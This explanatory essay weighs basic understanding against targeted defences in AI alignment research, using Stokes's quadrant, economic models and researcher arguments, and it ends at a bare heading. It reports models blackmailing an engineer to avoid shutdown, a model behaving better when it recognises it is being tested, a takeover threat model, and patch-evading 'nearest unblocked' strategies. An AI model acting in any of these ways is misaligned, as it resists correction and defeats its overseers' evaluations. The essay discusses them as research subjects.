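# General Understanding or Targeted Defences: How Alignment Research Should Divide Its Effort

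## What the choice is between

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as people intend and keeping them from doing harm. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, separate three of its aims: making systems reliably carry out the tasks people give them, keeping their use from worsening harmful trends in society, and preventing very capable future systems from pursuing objectives of their own against human interests. Whatever their aim, researchers and funders have to decide how closely to tie the work to particular dangers.

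General understanding is research meant to explain how AI systems learn and behave, rather than to address one anticipated failure. Targeted mitigation is a defence against one failure described in advance. That description, called a threat model, is a specific account of how harm would come about, including what the system does, why, and under what conditions.

Mechanistic interpretability is the best-known example of research for understanding. Its practitioners examine the internal parts of a neural network to work out what procedure it is carrying out. *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape* (Nanda, 2021) mentions one early success, in which researchers worked out from an image network's parameters the algorithm it used to detect curves. They wanted to find out whether a person could read a network at all, not to prevent a particular danger. Other researchers study generalisation,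 meaning how a network behaves on examples it has not met before. Classical statistics predicts that a model with too many adjustable parameters will fit its examples too closely and do worse on new ones. In deep learning that trend eventually reverses, and still larger networks do better. Researchers studying why this happens want to learn which network the training process produces, out of the many that would fit the training data equally well.

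Anthropic's response to blackmail by AI models is, by contrast, an example of targeted mitigation. In 2025 the company, which makes the Claude models, reported that models from across the industry would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Its first response, which *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) calls an obvious first step, was to generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios and train a model on transcripts in which the assistant turned down the unethical option. A smaller example is the second version of Petri, a tool that automatically tests models for bad behaviour. In January 2026 Anthropic made its scenarios more realistic, because a model that notices it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would.

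A defence that suits one threat model can be a mistake under another. Jha and colleagues give the example of hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods as fact. Researchers worried about misinformation want to reduce it, but those worried about an AI takeover may object unless specific countermeasures are added, because reducing hallucination makes the systems more competent. The choice of targeted defences therefore depends on which threat models researchers believe.

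### How models are trained, tested and examined

A language model first learns to predict text. Further training, called post-training, then shapes how it behaves as an assistant or agent. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) uses the model produced by initial training as the baseline for everything later. Post-training uses a finite set of examples, and a situation unlike those examples is out of distribution, as snow in Texas might be for a self-driving car.

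Developers look for bad behaviour partly through honeypot evaluations, which offer a model a tempting chance to misbehave. In the blackmail scenario, for example, the model comes across emails showing that the engineer who is due to wipe it soon is having an affair. An alignment audit is a wider investigation of a model, often before release, for hidden or harmful tendencies. Both lose much of their value when a model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

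Other tools work on a model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from that activity. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from the activity to change what the model does. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) classes both as lightweight tools, in contrast to complete reverse-engineering of a network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a more ambitious tool that breaks the activity into many separate features, each ideally meaningful to a person.

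Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 combined several of these. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) attributes this to the model having become much better at recognising tests and picking the most ethical action in them. When Anthropic's interpretability researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, misaligned behaviour reappeared at roughly 8%. The correction was only partial, so the true rate may be different.

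### Stokes's two questions

The American political scientist Donald Stokes thought that placing research on a line from basic to applied had misled science policy for decades, and in *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997) he proposed a replacement. Alignment research could be placed on the same line, with curve detectors at one end and blackmail training at the other. Stokes was criticising the view of research in *Science: the Endless Frontier*, a 1945 report by Vannevar Bush, the chief organiser of American wartime science. Bush held that scientists do basic research without thought of practical ends, but that this research sets the pace of technological improvement. Policymakers turned the first claim into a spectrum from basic to applied, and the second into a pipeline from one to the other.

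Louis Pasteur does not fit on the spectrum. He wanted to understand disease and fermentation at the most fundamental level, and he also wanted to deal with anthrax in sheep, spoiled wine and rabies, so he belongs at both ends, not at the midpoint. In *Completing the Bush Model*, a talk on the same theme, Stokes solves the problem by folding the line at its middle through ninety degrees. The result is a plane, with one axis for how far research seeks fundamental understanding and another for how far considerations of use inspire it.

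| | No particular use in view | A use in view |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks understanding** | Niels Bohr, on the structure of the atom. In alignment: how an image network detects curves | Louis Pasteur, on microbes. In alignment: finding out why a model blackmails in order to stop it |
| **Does not seek understanding** | Stokes left this box unnamed, noting that it is not empty | Thomas Edison, on electric lighting. In alignment: training a model to resist one known trick |

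Almost everyone in alignment research aims for safer AI, so if that counted as "use", nearly all the work would fall in the right-hand column. For the alignment entries, "use" therefore means that the researcher has a particular failure in mind. Stokes also insisted that both axes are matters of degree, and real projects move along them. Kutasov and colleagues wanted to fix one failure, and they came to understand it better by testing competing explanations. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the model's safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of ordinary chat, while the blackmail scenario had the model acting on its own with software tools.

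Stokes gave examples of what can happen when the two motives separate or meet. Edison heated a filament in a vacuum and noticed an odd effect, which he recorded in his notebook before going back to commercial lighting. Had he followed it up, Stokes suggests, he might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron. Irving Langmuir, by contrast, became fascinated by the surfaces of components that General Electric was manufacturing. His work on their physics won him a Nobel Prize and also laid the basis for company patents. No scientist had seen those surfaces until the technology produced them, and the same is true of large neural networks. Nobody could study how a model behaves when it is aware of being evaluated until someone had built a model capable of that awareness, which limits how far general understanding can get ahead of engineering.

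Stokes's scheme classifies research, and how much of each kind to fund is a separate question. The scheme does not imply that everyone should work in Pasteur's box, where one project serves both motives, and *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant* makes clear that Stokes did not recommend that governments favour it.

### Nanda's 2021 division

Neel Nanda gave an early statement of this choice within alignment research in December 2021, shortly after he started working on interpretability at Anthropic. He sorted the field by motivation into five approaches. Three were making plans for building safe advanced AI, doing conceptual work to reduce confusion, and recruiting more researchers. The other two correspond roughly to the two sides of this choice.

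People who address threat models start from a specific story of catastrophe and do whatever work they expect to help with it. Nanda picked out three such stories. In the first, a system pursues goals that differ from its makers' goals and hides this until it is powerful enough to take over. In the second, society hands more and more decisions to systems that optimise easily measured stand-ins for what people value. In the third, many actors have powerful AI and fail to coordinate. People who prefer what Nanda called robustly good approaches doubt that anyone can predict which story will happen, so they choose work that would help in many of them. His examples were interpretability, forecasting, and robustness, the study of how to keep systems from breaking on unfamiliar or hostile inputs.

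Nanda was candid about the price of each. A threat model supplies a chain of reasoning that others can inspect, but one bad link can undo it. The case for a robustly good approach is a bundle of rough arguments. It is harder to examine, though it does not hang on any single belief. He also warned that much research fits more than one category. Interpretability was his leading example of robustly good work, yet among his reasons for it was a specific threat: that training may produce a system with a goal other than the intended one, which performs just as well on the training data and so stays invisible from outside. (By late 2025 Nanda was at Google DeepMind, whose interpretability team had turned from complete reverse-engineering towards more immediate safety problems.)

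Nanda's division does not quite match the one between understanding and mitigation. For example, a training technique that makes a network more robust to all sorts of strange inputs is robustly good in his sense, though it need not explain anything.

### Broad methods without explanations

People often confuse these two properties, arguing that because a general method beat a narrow patch, the field should fund more basic understanding. The blackmail work illustrates the difference. Training on transcripts that closely resembled the test lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%, although better-written responses later lowered it much further. Kutasov and colleagues then trained on conversations less like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. This matched the best result from the test-like transcripts with about one twenty-eighth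 of the text, and the model also did better on a wider assessment of its behaviour.

The advice data was therefore the broader remedy. Its creators say they cannot fully explain several of their findings, including why a model absorbs its developer's written principles better from documents than from chats with the same content. Their result supports broad training. It supports research for understanding only to the extent that their earlier diagnosis led them to the remedy, which the experiment did not measure. Conversely, research can produce real understanding that protects nobody, such as a full account of how a network detects curves.

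### The average researcher and the next one

A research portfolio is how a field or funder divides its money and staff among lines of work. The question of what the overall portfolio should look like is about an average, but a graduate student choosing a project, or a foundation with one more grant to give, needs to know about the marginal researcher, the next person to be added or moved.

The answers can conflict. Suppose ten people working on understanding have produced 100 units of safety, or 10 each, and fifty people working on targeted defences have produced 200, or 4 each. On average output, understanding looks much better. But suppose the ten have already made the easy discoveries, so that an eleventh would add 2 units, while a fifty-first person on defences would add 3. The next recruit should then go to defences, even if the first ten people on understanding were the field's best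 hires.

Many statements that sound like verdicts on a whole line of research are only about whether to shift some effort toward or away from it. Nanda's 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, argues that "on the margin" more researchers who share its authors' goals should work on interpretability pragmatically. It also states that ambitious reverse-engineering is not useless and need not stop. Someone could accept both claims and still think the field has too little basic research, if the researchers now free to move are much better at applied work. The invented numbers left out such differences in ability between researchers.

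### Which failure a finding helps with

A finding from research on one failure may help against that failure, against another failure already on developers' lists, or against an unforeseen failure, meaning one that was on nobody's list before it appeared. The second and third cases are spillovers, which are benefits (or harms) outside the work's funded purpose. Advocates of general understanding often base their case on unforeseen failures, because nobody can commission a targeted defence against a danger that nobody has described.

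In *Serendipity*, Yaqub (2016) sorted more than a hundred stories of unplanned benefits from the history of science by whether the researcher had a defined problem in mind and whether the discovery solved that problem or a different one. Charles Goodyear had spent a decade trying to make rubber withstand heat when he solved the problem by accident, after a mixture of rubber and sulphur touched a hot stove. The investigators of a mustard gas exposure in 1943 were trying to find out whether the enemy had dropped a bomb. They noticed that the soldiers' white blood cell counts were falling, and modern chemotherapy followed. Wilhelm Röntgen was tinkering with another physicist's experiments when he came across X-rays.

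The closest parallel to an unforeseen failure comes from the chemist Édouard Bénédictus. In 1903 he dropped a flask and saw that it cracked without flying apart, because a dried film of cellulose nitrate held the pieces together. He had no use for this at the time. Later he learned that flying glass was injuring people in car accidents, and he used what he had seen to make safety glass.

Two of these four discoveries came out of targeted work, and Yaqub concludes that serendipity does not necessarily strengthen the case for basic research or weaken the case for targeted research. He also found the two kinds of research hard to tell apart. Constantin Fahlberg, for example, discovered saccharin during an open-ended programme on the properties of sugar, but a sugar importer had set up the programme.

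### What would count as evidence

The ideal experiment would take two copies of the field, put more effort into general understanding in one and targeted mitigation in the other, and compare the resulting harm. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can look for evidence that should exist if one side is right. If general understanding deserves a larger share, tools from untargeted research should sometimes have caught a failure that nobody had listed, and done so sooner or with fewer resources than the alternatives. If targeted mitigation deserves a larger share, fixes for listed failures should carry over to others, and simple methods should do about as well as tools that grew out of deeper study.

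Collected stories cannot show how often serendipity occurs. Yaqub drew his cases from the archive of the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who had gathered episodes that somebody thought serendipitous, so the collection contains no fair sample of research that led nowhere. *Serendipity* (Sampat and Yaqub, 2015), a study of research funded by the US National Institutes of Health, starts from the position that serendipity "is a hypothesis, not a fact", meaning that its frequency has to be measured.

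Experiments on AI models can count as evidence, but they have trouble with unforeseen failures, the case that matters most, because a failure is no longer unforeseen once an experimenter writes a test for it. The usual substitute is to keep the test separate from the training. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose initial training predated the published blackmail scenario, so that training could not have included it. But the people designing the new training data knew what they hoped to prevent. The study's honeypots covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that a score of zero on such tests cannot rule out harmful actions elsewhere. Such a test is a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a goal concerning future ones, and its results cannot show how well it stands in for that goal.

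Deciding how to divide the next million dollars between general understanding and targeted defences requires knowing how much of the danger comes from failures already identified, how much another researcher of each kind would reduce that danger, and how many of each are already at work. A training experiment helps estimate a researcher's effect, but only for one method and a few failures. A survey of the field's staff helps count the researchers. The share of danger from identified failures is a forecast about systems that do not exist yet, and two people who agree on every experimental result can still divide the money differently because they disagree about that forecast.

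## Formal models of how to split research effort

In the late 1950s, economists began asking whether a market economy does enough research, and of the right kinds. Two early papers by people at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, were Richard Nelson's *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) and Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Both concluded that private firms would do too little basic research.

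### Why markets undersupply basic research

Nelson argued that successful basic research is often useful in several fields, and nobody can say in advance which ones, so a firm that pays for it can expect to use only part of what it finds. Firms with many lines of business can expect to use more of it. Nelson's example was Wallace Carothers, a Du Pont chemist who began working on long-chain molecules with no product in mind. The company expected any breakthrough in a new field of chemistry to be worth something to it, and the work eventually led to nylon. In *Back to Basics*, Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde (2019) retell the case and estimate from French data that firms fail to capture 68% of basic research's spillovers across industries.

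Arrow treated invention as the production of information, which is hard to sell. A buyer cannot judge its value until he has it, and by then he has no need to pay. Passing it on costs almost nothing, so the efficient price is close to zero, but at that price nobody has a reason to produce it. Patents help only a little. If elaborate tests show that a metal resists heat, the discoverer might charge everyone who uses the metal for that property, but could hardly charge another inventor who takes the hint and tests chemically related metals. Basic research produces little except such hints, since only other researchers use it directly. It is also risky, but insuring researchers against failure would give them less reason to succeed.

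This reasoning suggests which way to shift research effort, but not how far. Arrow thought that a public funder could probably do no better than estimate the returns on past research and raise or lower spending accordingly. An essay published by BBVA OpenMind similarly complains that although everyone accepts that science brings unexpected benefits, this hardly helps a government decide how much to spend on research or how to divide the money among fields.

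Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, stood by most of his old argument and corrected parts of it. He had half believed that basic researchers take little interest in applications, until he studied the history of the transistor. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories had built an amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted, so Shockley went back to the theory of semiconductors. Nelson also came to think that he and Arrow had been too ready to describe the uncertainty of research with tidy probabilities. In many cases nobody had imagined what would happen, let alone assigned it a probability, and this is true by definition of unforeseen failures of AI systems.

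### An AI company and a philanthropic funder

An AI company meets only some of the conditions for undersupply. If it sells one family of models to programmers, hospitals and schools, all three businesses can use a finding about how those models generalise, much as Du Pont's businesses could use findings in chemistry. It can also bear the risk, because a large corporation running many small projects acts, as Arrow put it, as its own insurance company.

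A company that funds research into general understanding struggles to capture the benefit. Findings spread through publications and through staff who change employers, and those that make everyone's models safer also help competitors and the public, who pay nothing for them. Targeted mitigation has the same problem, since rivals can copy a published recipe for training against blackmail. But a company gets some credit for fixing a failure that customers and regulators have already seen, and very little for reducing a danger that nobody has described. Companies are therefore likely to underfund both kinds of safety research, and work against unforeseen failures most of all. Understanding that also makes models more capable is an exception, because the company can sell the result.

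A philanthropic funder doesn't need to profit from research, so it loses nothing when others use its results for free. This is why Arrow looked to governments and non-profit institutions to fund the research that companies leave undone. His argument gives such a funder a reason to look for that research, but no reason to add to it if other philanthropists already fund enough. It does not show that general understanding is worth more than targeted defences.

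Governments have their own biases when they fund research. Arrow cites his RAND colleague Charles Hitch for the view that they are reluctant to fund risky inventions. A government may also count only the benefits to its own country. A VoxEU column describes a model in which countries set their basic research budgets separately and typically spend too little in total, because ideas cross borders.

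### A worked model

The following illustrative model uses invented numbers to show how the answer depends on its parameters, which nobody has measured for AI.

A share n of all the risk comes from named threats, meaning failures for which somebody has already written a threat model. The rest, 1 − n, comes from unforeseen failures. The field has one unit of effort and puts t of it into targeted mitigation and g = 1 − t into general understanding. Targeted effort cuts only the named risk, multiplying it by e^(−at). General effort cuts all the risk, multiplying it by e^(−bg), but it is less efficient against any one failure, so b is smaller than a. The exponentials build in diminishing returns, because each further bit of effort removes the same proportion of a shrinking total. As a fraction of the starting risk, what remains is:

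R(t) = e^(−b(1 − t)) × [n e^(−at) + 1 − n]

To find the best t, take the logarithm and set its derivative to zero:

b = a × n e^(−at) / [n e^(−at) + 1 − n]

The fraction on the right, leaving out the a in front, is the share of the remaining risk that comes from named threats. Targeted work is the better use of the next bit of effort as long as that share is above b/a, and below it general work is better. Solving for t gives:

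t = (1/a) ln[(a − b)n / (b(1 − n))]

When n is at most b/a, the formula gives zero or less, so the best t is 0. The table uses a = 3 and b = 1, so targeted work is three times as efficient against the threats it addresses.

| Share of risk from named threats (n) | Best targeted share (t) | Risk left at best split | Risk left if all effort is general | Risk left if all effort is targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
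| 0.8 | 0.69 | 22% | 37% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 35% | 37% | 52% |
| 1/3 | 0 | 37% | 37% | 68% |

The best split depends heavily on n, which is the hardest number to estimate because of Nelson's point about unimagined outcomes. But mistakes in choosing the split are not all equally harmful. With these parameters, a field that does only general work is left with at most 37% of the risk, whereas one that does only targeted work is left with all the risk from unforeseen failures, and possibly more.

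The best share of targeted work also depends on the size of the field, because the best amount stays the same whatever the total effort. With n = 0.5 that amount is 0.23 units, so a field with only 0.2 units should spend everything on targeted defences, while a field with 2 units should give them about 12%. The model assumes a fixed list of threats, whereas in reality people keep adding to it. With a fixed list, another specialist has less and less to do once the field has dealt with most of the named risk.

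### What a deadline changes

So far general work has always been finished in time. Suppose instead that dangerous systems may arrive first, that general work has a half chance of being ready, and that it does nothing if it is late. The expected risk becomes:

[n e^(−at) + 1 − n] × [½ + ½ e^(−b(1 − t))]

For n = 0.5, the best t rises from 0.23 to about 0.62. A field that kept the old split would still face 55% of the risk, compared with 49% at the new one. For n = 1/3, the best share for targeted work rises from zero to 0.43, and for n = 0.8 it is now almost 1. Even a one in ten chance of lateness raises the best t for n = 0.5 to about 0.33.

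Even someone who thinks that half the danger is unforeseen can therefore be justified in shifting heavily toward targeted work if they believe that dangerous AI is close. The calculation favours targeted defences by assuming that they are always ready. If AI systems that do research can finish slow projects sooner, the best split moves back toward general work.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats b as a known number, but returns to research are often heavy-tailed, meaning that a few projects produce most of the value. Suppose, as a crude version, that general effort has a one in ten chance of b = 10 and otherwise achieves nothing, so the average is still 1. With n = 0.5 and no deadline, the best t rises from 0.23 to about 0.84. It rises because risk cannot fall below zero, so a breakthrough ten times as powerful does not protect ten times as well. This may seem surprising, since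 people often defend basic research by pointing to its rare breakthroughs. The effect is weaker if the field makes many independent bets, because luck then averages out. Heavy tails also create a bias against general effort, because anyone who estimates b from typical projects, most of which fail, will set it too low.

General understanding can also make targeted work take less effort. Nelson describes how strong science lets an inventor see which paths are likely to be dead ends and test a design without building it at full scale. If a is 3(1 + g) instead of 3, the best share for general work at n = 0.8 rises from 0.31 to about 0.53. At n = 0.5 the split hardly changes, and at n = 1/3 the share for targeted work rises from 0 to 0.13, because there are now better defences to build. This effect, which the model omits when a is fixed at 3, favours doing both kinds of work over specialising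 in either.

Finally, failures may be correlated. If some unforeseen failures share causes with named ones, a fix for the named ones will partly work on them too, which has the same effect as raising n. If two fifths of the unforeseen risk shares causes in this way, a true n of 0.5 acts like 0.7, and the best t is 0.51. But defences can also be correlated. If one ability, such as recognising a test, lets a model get past many separate safeguards at once, targeted work has a lower a than we would estimate from each safeguard's own record, and the best split shifts toward general work.

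### Broad and targeted work in macrostrategy

Macrostrategy is the study of which large choices most affect humanity's long-run prospects. Much of it concerns existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could achieve. Writers in this field have argued about a similar split since at least 2013, mostly without equations.

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, distinguished broad from targeted attempts to influence the far future and placed them on a spectrum. Better education for talented young people is very broad, because its benefits come from ripple effects that nobody can foresee, while preventing an asteroid from hitting the Earth is very targeted. Beckstead wrote that no one knew where on the spectrum the best opportunities were. In a talk two months later, *How to compare broad and targeted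 attempts to shape the far future*, he asked whether to concentrate on specific pivotal challenges or on humanity's general capacity to deal with whatever comes.

On that scale, nearly all alignment research is targeted. *Can we know what to do about AI?*, an introduction to an email exchange about early AI safety work, uses AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's mathematical research as its example of a highly targeted intervention, although that research was foundational theory. Beckstead's categories therefore do not match the distinction between general understanding and targeted mitigation, but the reasoning about ignorance still applies.

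*Broad vs. narrow interventions*, a reference page on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, collects several versions of that reasoning. Beckstead imagined someone in 1500 who reads about telephones in a novel and wants later generations to have good long-distance communication. Designing a telephone would be useless, but becoming a teacher or defending science against its political and religious enemies might help. Brian Tomasik imagined an altruist in 1800 who didn't know most of modern economics, physics and biology. This person would almost certainly have backed the wrong specific cause, but could have guessed that peace and wisdom would matter.

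The philosopher Toby Ord replied in his book *The Precipice* (2020) that such comparisons are misleading, because most existential risk now comes from technologies developed since the mid-twentieth century. People in 1500 could not have worked on those technologies. He added that broad work gets tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted work, so an additional unit of effort probably achieves more when it is targeted.

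The first reply has become stronger for AI, since researchers can now watch real systems misbehave. It is weaker for failures that only much more capable systems would show, because someone designing defences against them is still somewhat like the man with the telephone sketches. The funding ratio does not apply at all to the split within alignment, because it compares work on existential risk with things like education.

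The EA Forum also distinguishes two features that the word "broad" often conflates, which are the number of steps between the work and its benefit and the number of different paths by which the benefit can arrive. Promoting peace has many of both, and handing out bed nets has few of either. In alignment, however, training a model on ethical advice, as Kutasov and colleagues did, takes effect in a few steps but can work against many kinds of misbehaviour. A deadline favours work with few steps, and unforeseen failures favour work with many paths, so this kind of research looks good on both grounds.

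### When to do the work

Ord (2014) had earlier treated the problem as one of timing in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He argued that the main reason to wait is nearsightedness, since someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may find that it was not the most important risk, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. He found it quite plausible that specific research done now is worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. Recruiting people, learning skills and correcting the direction of a movement are worth more when done early. Research with what he called serial depth, a long chain of stages that must be done in order, is also worth more when done early, although he was least certain of this effect.

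Ord concluded that the next decade should go mainly to setting direction and building capacity, with more of the direct research on particular risks in the decades after. Both sides of the alignment split are direct research, but nearsightedness is worse for targeted mitigation, which depends on more details being right. In the worked model, this lowers a. If today's defences lose half their effect by the time anyone needs them, a falls from 3 to 1.5, and at n = 0.5 targeted work should then get none of the budget. General understanding suffers less from nearsightedness and probably has more serial depth, so the case for starting it early is stronger. Ord did allow for some early research to find out whether a risk is credible and which parts of it to focus on.

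Ord's 2014 advice assumed a long wait for roughly human-level AI, based on a survey of 174 experts whose median date was 2040. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) gives 2038 as his own median for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the pace of scientific progress. The definitions differ, but the expected date has hardly moved while the time left has roughly halved. His 80% interval is wide, from 3 to 100 years.

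Given that spread, Ord recommends that governments and academics do more to hedge against early arrival. He thinks the people already working on AI risk hedge strongly, and he worries that some have gone beyond hedging and are betting on an early date. He lists foundational research, completing a PhD and founding a research field among the activities that produce benefits only after some years. In an interview with Wiblin, he accepted that work for short timelines has the advantages of being more concrete and more neglected, but he still wanted a balanced portfolio.

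Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, tried to calculate the value of such a hedge. He compared safety work for a world where human-level AI arrives within 20 years with work for one where it arrives in 20 to 70 years. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he argued, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work done, so one more unit of work is worth about 1/x when the total will be x. If AI arrives later, people will have decades more to work on the problem, and perhaps more money and attention, so today's effort will be a smaller part of the total. The value of a unit of "soon" work relative to "later" work is then the product of three ratios: how likely the early world is compared with the late one, how relevant present work is to the sooner problem compared with the later one, and how much total work the later problem will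 receive compared with the sooner one.

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied guesses, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is about 3.3, so work on the early scenario came out roughly three times as valuable even though early arrival seemed much less likely. A second model assumed that work done now attracts more work later, so that effort on both problems keeps growing exponentially. That reversed the result and made later-focused work about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two.

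The inputs were very uncertain. In the first model, multiplying the lowest guesses together gives about 0.12 and multiplying the highest gives about 153, a range wide enough to support almost any policy. The paper's reasoning about neglect is more durable, as is its remark that an early deadline favours direct work based on narrower assumptions, "so that we have some cases solved". With more time, a comprehensive approach might be better. The deadline produces the same shift in the worked model, and Cotton-Barratt reached it by thinking about how many other people will have time to help.

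### Exploring and exploiting

All of this reflects what decision theorists call the explore–exploit trade-off. Exploring means trying options partly to learn how good they are, and exploiting means using the one that looks best so far. Someone spending a month in a strange town should try plenty of restaurants in the first week but return to a favourite on the last night, when there is no time left to use what they might learn from a new one. Ord's case for setting direction early depends on having later years in which to benefit, whereas Cotton-Barratt argues for direct work because those years may not come.

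Arrow had given a version of the rule for research. At the start nobody knows much about which lines of investigation are promising, so a funder should support a wide variety and drop the weaker ones as results come in. This works only if projects share their results freely, and AI companies have commercial reasons to keep some of theirs private. Supporting a wide variety also gets harder as each attempt becomes more expensive. In a comment printed with Arrow's paper, Hitch recalled that before the Second World War the Army Air Corps had manufacturers build and fly competing prototypes. Once an aircraft or missile cost between half a billion and two billion dollars to develop, the Air Force usually chose from drawings, when it was hard to choose wisely.

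Research aimed at general understanding is often exploratory, but not always, and work on targeted defences can be exploratory too. A laboratory that tries ten defences against deception and drops the seven that fail is exploring. A team that has spent years applying the same reverse-engineering method to different networks may have stopped exploring. Alignment researchers also cannot plan to explore first and exploit afterwards, because nobody knows how much time they have. Cotton-Barratt suggested running separate efforts for the early and late scenarios instead of looking for a single strategy that handles both well.

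## What alignment researchers argue

The worked model left open how much of the danger people have already identified, how well targeted defences work against that part, and whether general research can finish in time. Alignment researchers disagree about all three. They have argued mostly in blog posts and comment threads, using analogies and their own research experience, so each premise needs to be checked separately.

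### The nearest unblocked strategy

Yudkowsky's main argument against relying on patches appears in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. Suppose an AI system chooses whichever action scores highest on some criterion, and that action, X, turns out to be harmful. Its developers add a penalty, P, which they think covers everything like X. The system then takes the next-best action, which may well be X′, the closest thing to X that does not trigger P.

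His example is a system that is meant to make people happy and does so by giving them heroin. If the developers forbid heroin, the system will probably find another drug or trick that does nearly the same job. The repair seems to work until the system can consider more options, and then the developers need another one. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains that the new behaviour tends to be very close to the banned one because the banned one probably had a high score, and slight variations on it are likely to score well too.

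The argument needs three conditions, which *Nearest unblocked strategy* spells out. The system must be searching for ways to reach a goal, so that blocking one route sends it to another. The setting must be too complicated for anyone to list all the neighbours of X. And the developers must be unable to give the system a complete definition of what they value. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because a programmer can check all nine squares and confirm that none of the others works like the centre. Chess fails the third. Nobody can list all the good moves, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning and so doesn't need an endless series of patches. (A very weak chess program might still need them. If it kept throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for some strange reason, forbidding that might lead it to throw the queen onto the left edge.)

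Language models meet these conditions only in part. A chatbot answering a factual question does little searching for ways to reach a goal, though a model trained to complete long tasks by any route that works does more. The third condition has weakened most. Yudkowsky accepted that developers could forbid "low-value" solutions if the system's concept of low value covered everything people mean by it, but he doubted that any set of human-labelled examples would convey the concept. Models trained on vast amounts of human writing capture such concepts much better than he seems to have expected, which may be why Kutasov and colleagues could reduce blackmail by training on ethical advice. But a model can have a concept without acting on it, and the argument still applies to a system that can identify what its developers would dislike and pursues something other than what they want.

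A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* objected that people who patch real chatbots know their systems well enough to tell when to fix the model itself, and that their patches cover more than a single case. That is a fair point about failures that developers can see. But if the failure that replaces a patched one is harder to detect, they will not know there is anything left to patch.

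The worked model can include this effect by assuming that a fraction d of the named risk that targeted work removes comes back through neighbouring routes that nobody has described. The formula for the best split then uses n(1 − d) in place of n. If named threats make up 80% of the risk and half of what the field removes comes back, the field should divide its effort as though named threats made up 40%. The best targeted share then falls from 0.69 to about 0.10. If a quarter comes back, the best share is about 0.37. Nobody has measured d, and it probably differs a lot between a filter that blocks certain words and training that changes how a model makes decisions.

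Even if d is large, the field may not need explanatory research. Yudkowsky himself suggested confining AI systems to a conservative set of approved strategies, instead of allowing anything not on a blacklist. This would be a broad safeguard, and engineers might be able to build it without explaining how the system works. The argument supports explanatory research only if engineers would need it to decide which strategies to approve or to notice X′.

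### Deconfusion

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has argued that people do not yet understand the alignment problem well enough to state it. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) called the remedy deconfusion, meaning becoming able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gave the example of infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty, Soares was no longer confused about it, although he was a worse mathematician than they were, because he could learn coherent concepts that Georg Cantor and others had since developed. He thought that conversations about AI risk in 1998 had been similarly confused, with people objecting that the economy was already superintelligent or that somebody could just unplug the machine.

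Soares's case for applying this to alignment starts from the claim that very capable AI will use powerful optimisation on the world, and that the more powerful the optimisation is, the more precisely people will have to aim it. He argued that today's concepts of "optimisation" and "aiming" are too vague for that, citing as evidence that he had to take care to avoid nonsense when he explained them himself. Developers will not have to improve the concepts before building such AI, because trial and error can produce intelligence without them. Evolution produced human intelligence this way, and although it selected for genetic fitness, the people it produced like ice cream and use birth control. Finally, Soares thought it very possible that researchers could clear up enough of the confusion before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability across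 most kinds of work.

The comparison with evolution is a good reason to worry that training can produce goals nobody intended. It is much less help in choosing a remedy, since someone with the same worry could test models for unintended goals or restrict what they can do. Soares's historical examples also support both sides. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with electromagnetic discoveries, guided by intuitions he could not formalise, and James Clerk Maxwell later condensed the discoveries into three lines. Maxwell's equations let other physicists build on the work quickly, but Faraday had made his discoveries without them.

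The riskiest premise concerned timing. One of MIRI's new projects was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts their parameters to reduce errors. Soares expected systems built on the principles of 2018 to remain too opaque to align, even if researchers made major progress on their robustness. Companies kept using gradient descent, so new foundations can now help only if their concepts apply to existing networks or if someone persuades the companies to switch.

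Soares acknowledged that most outsiders would consider this "blue sky" research with no practical interest. He wrote that for the time being they would have to judge its progress mainly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. MIRI had also stopped publishing its results by default. A funder therefore had to rely heavily on the researchers' own sense of whether they were becoming less confused, which could be mistaken.

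### Breakthroughs without a plan

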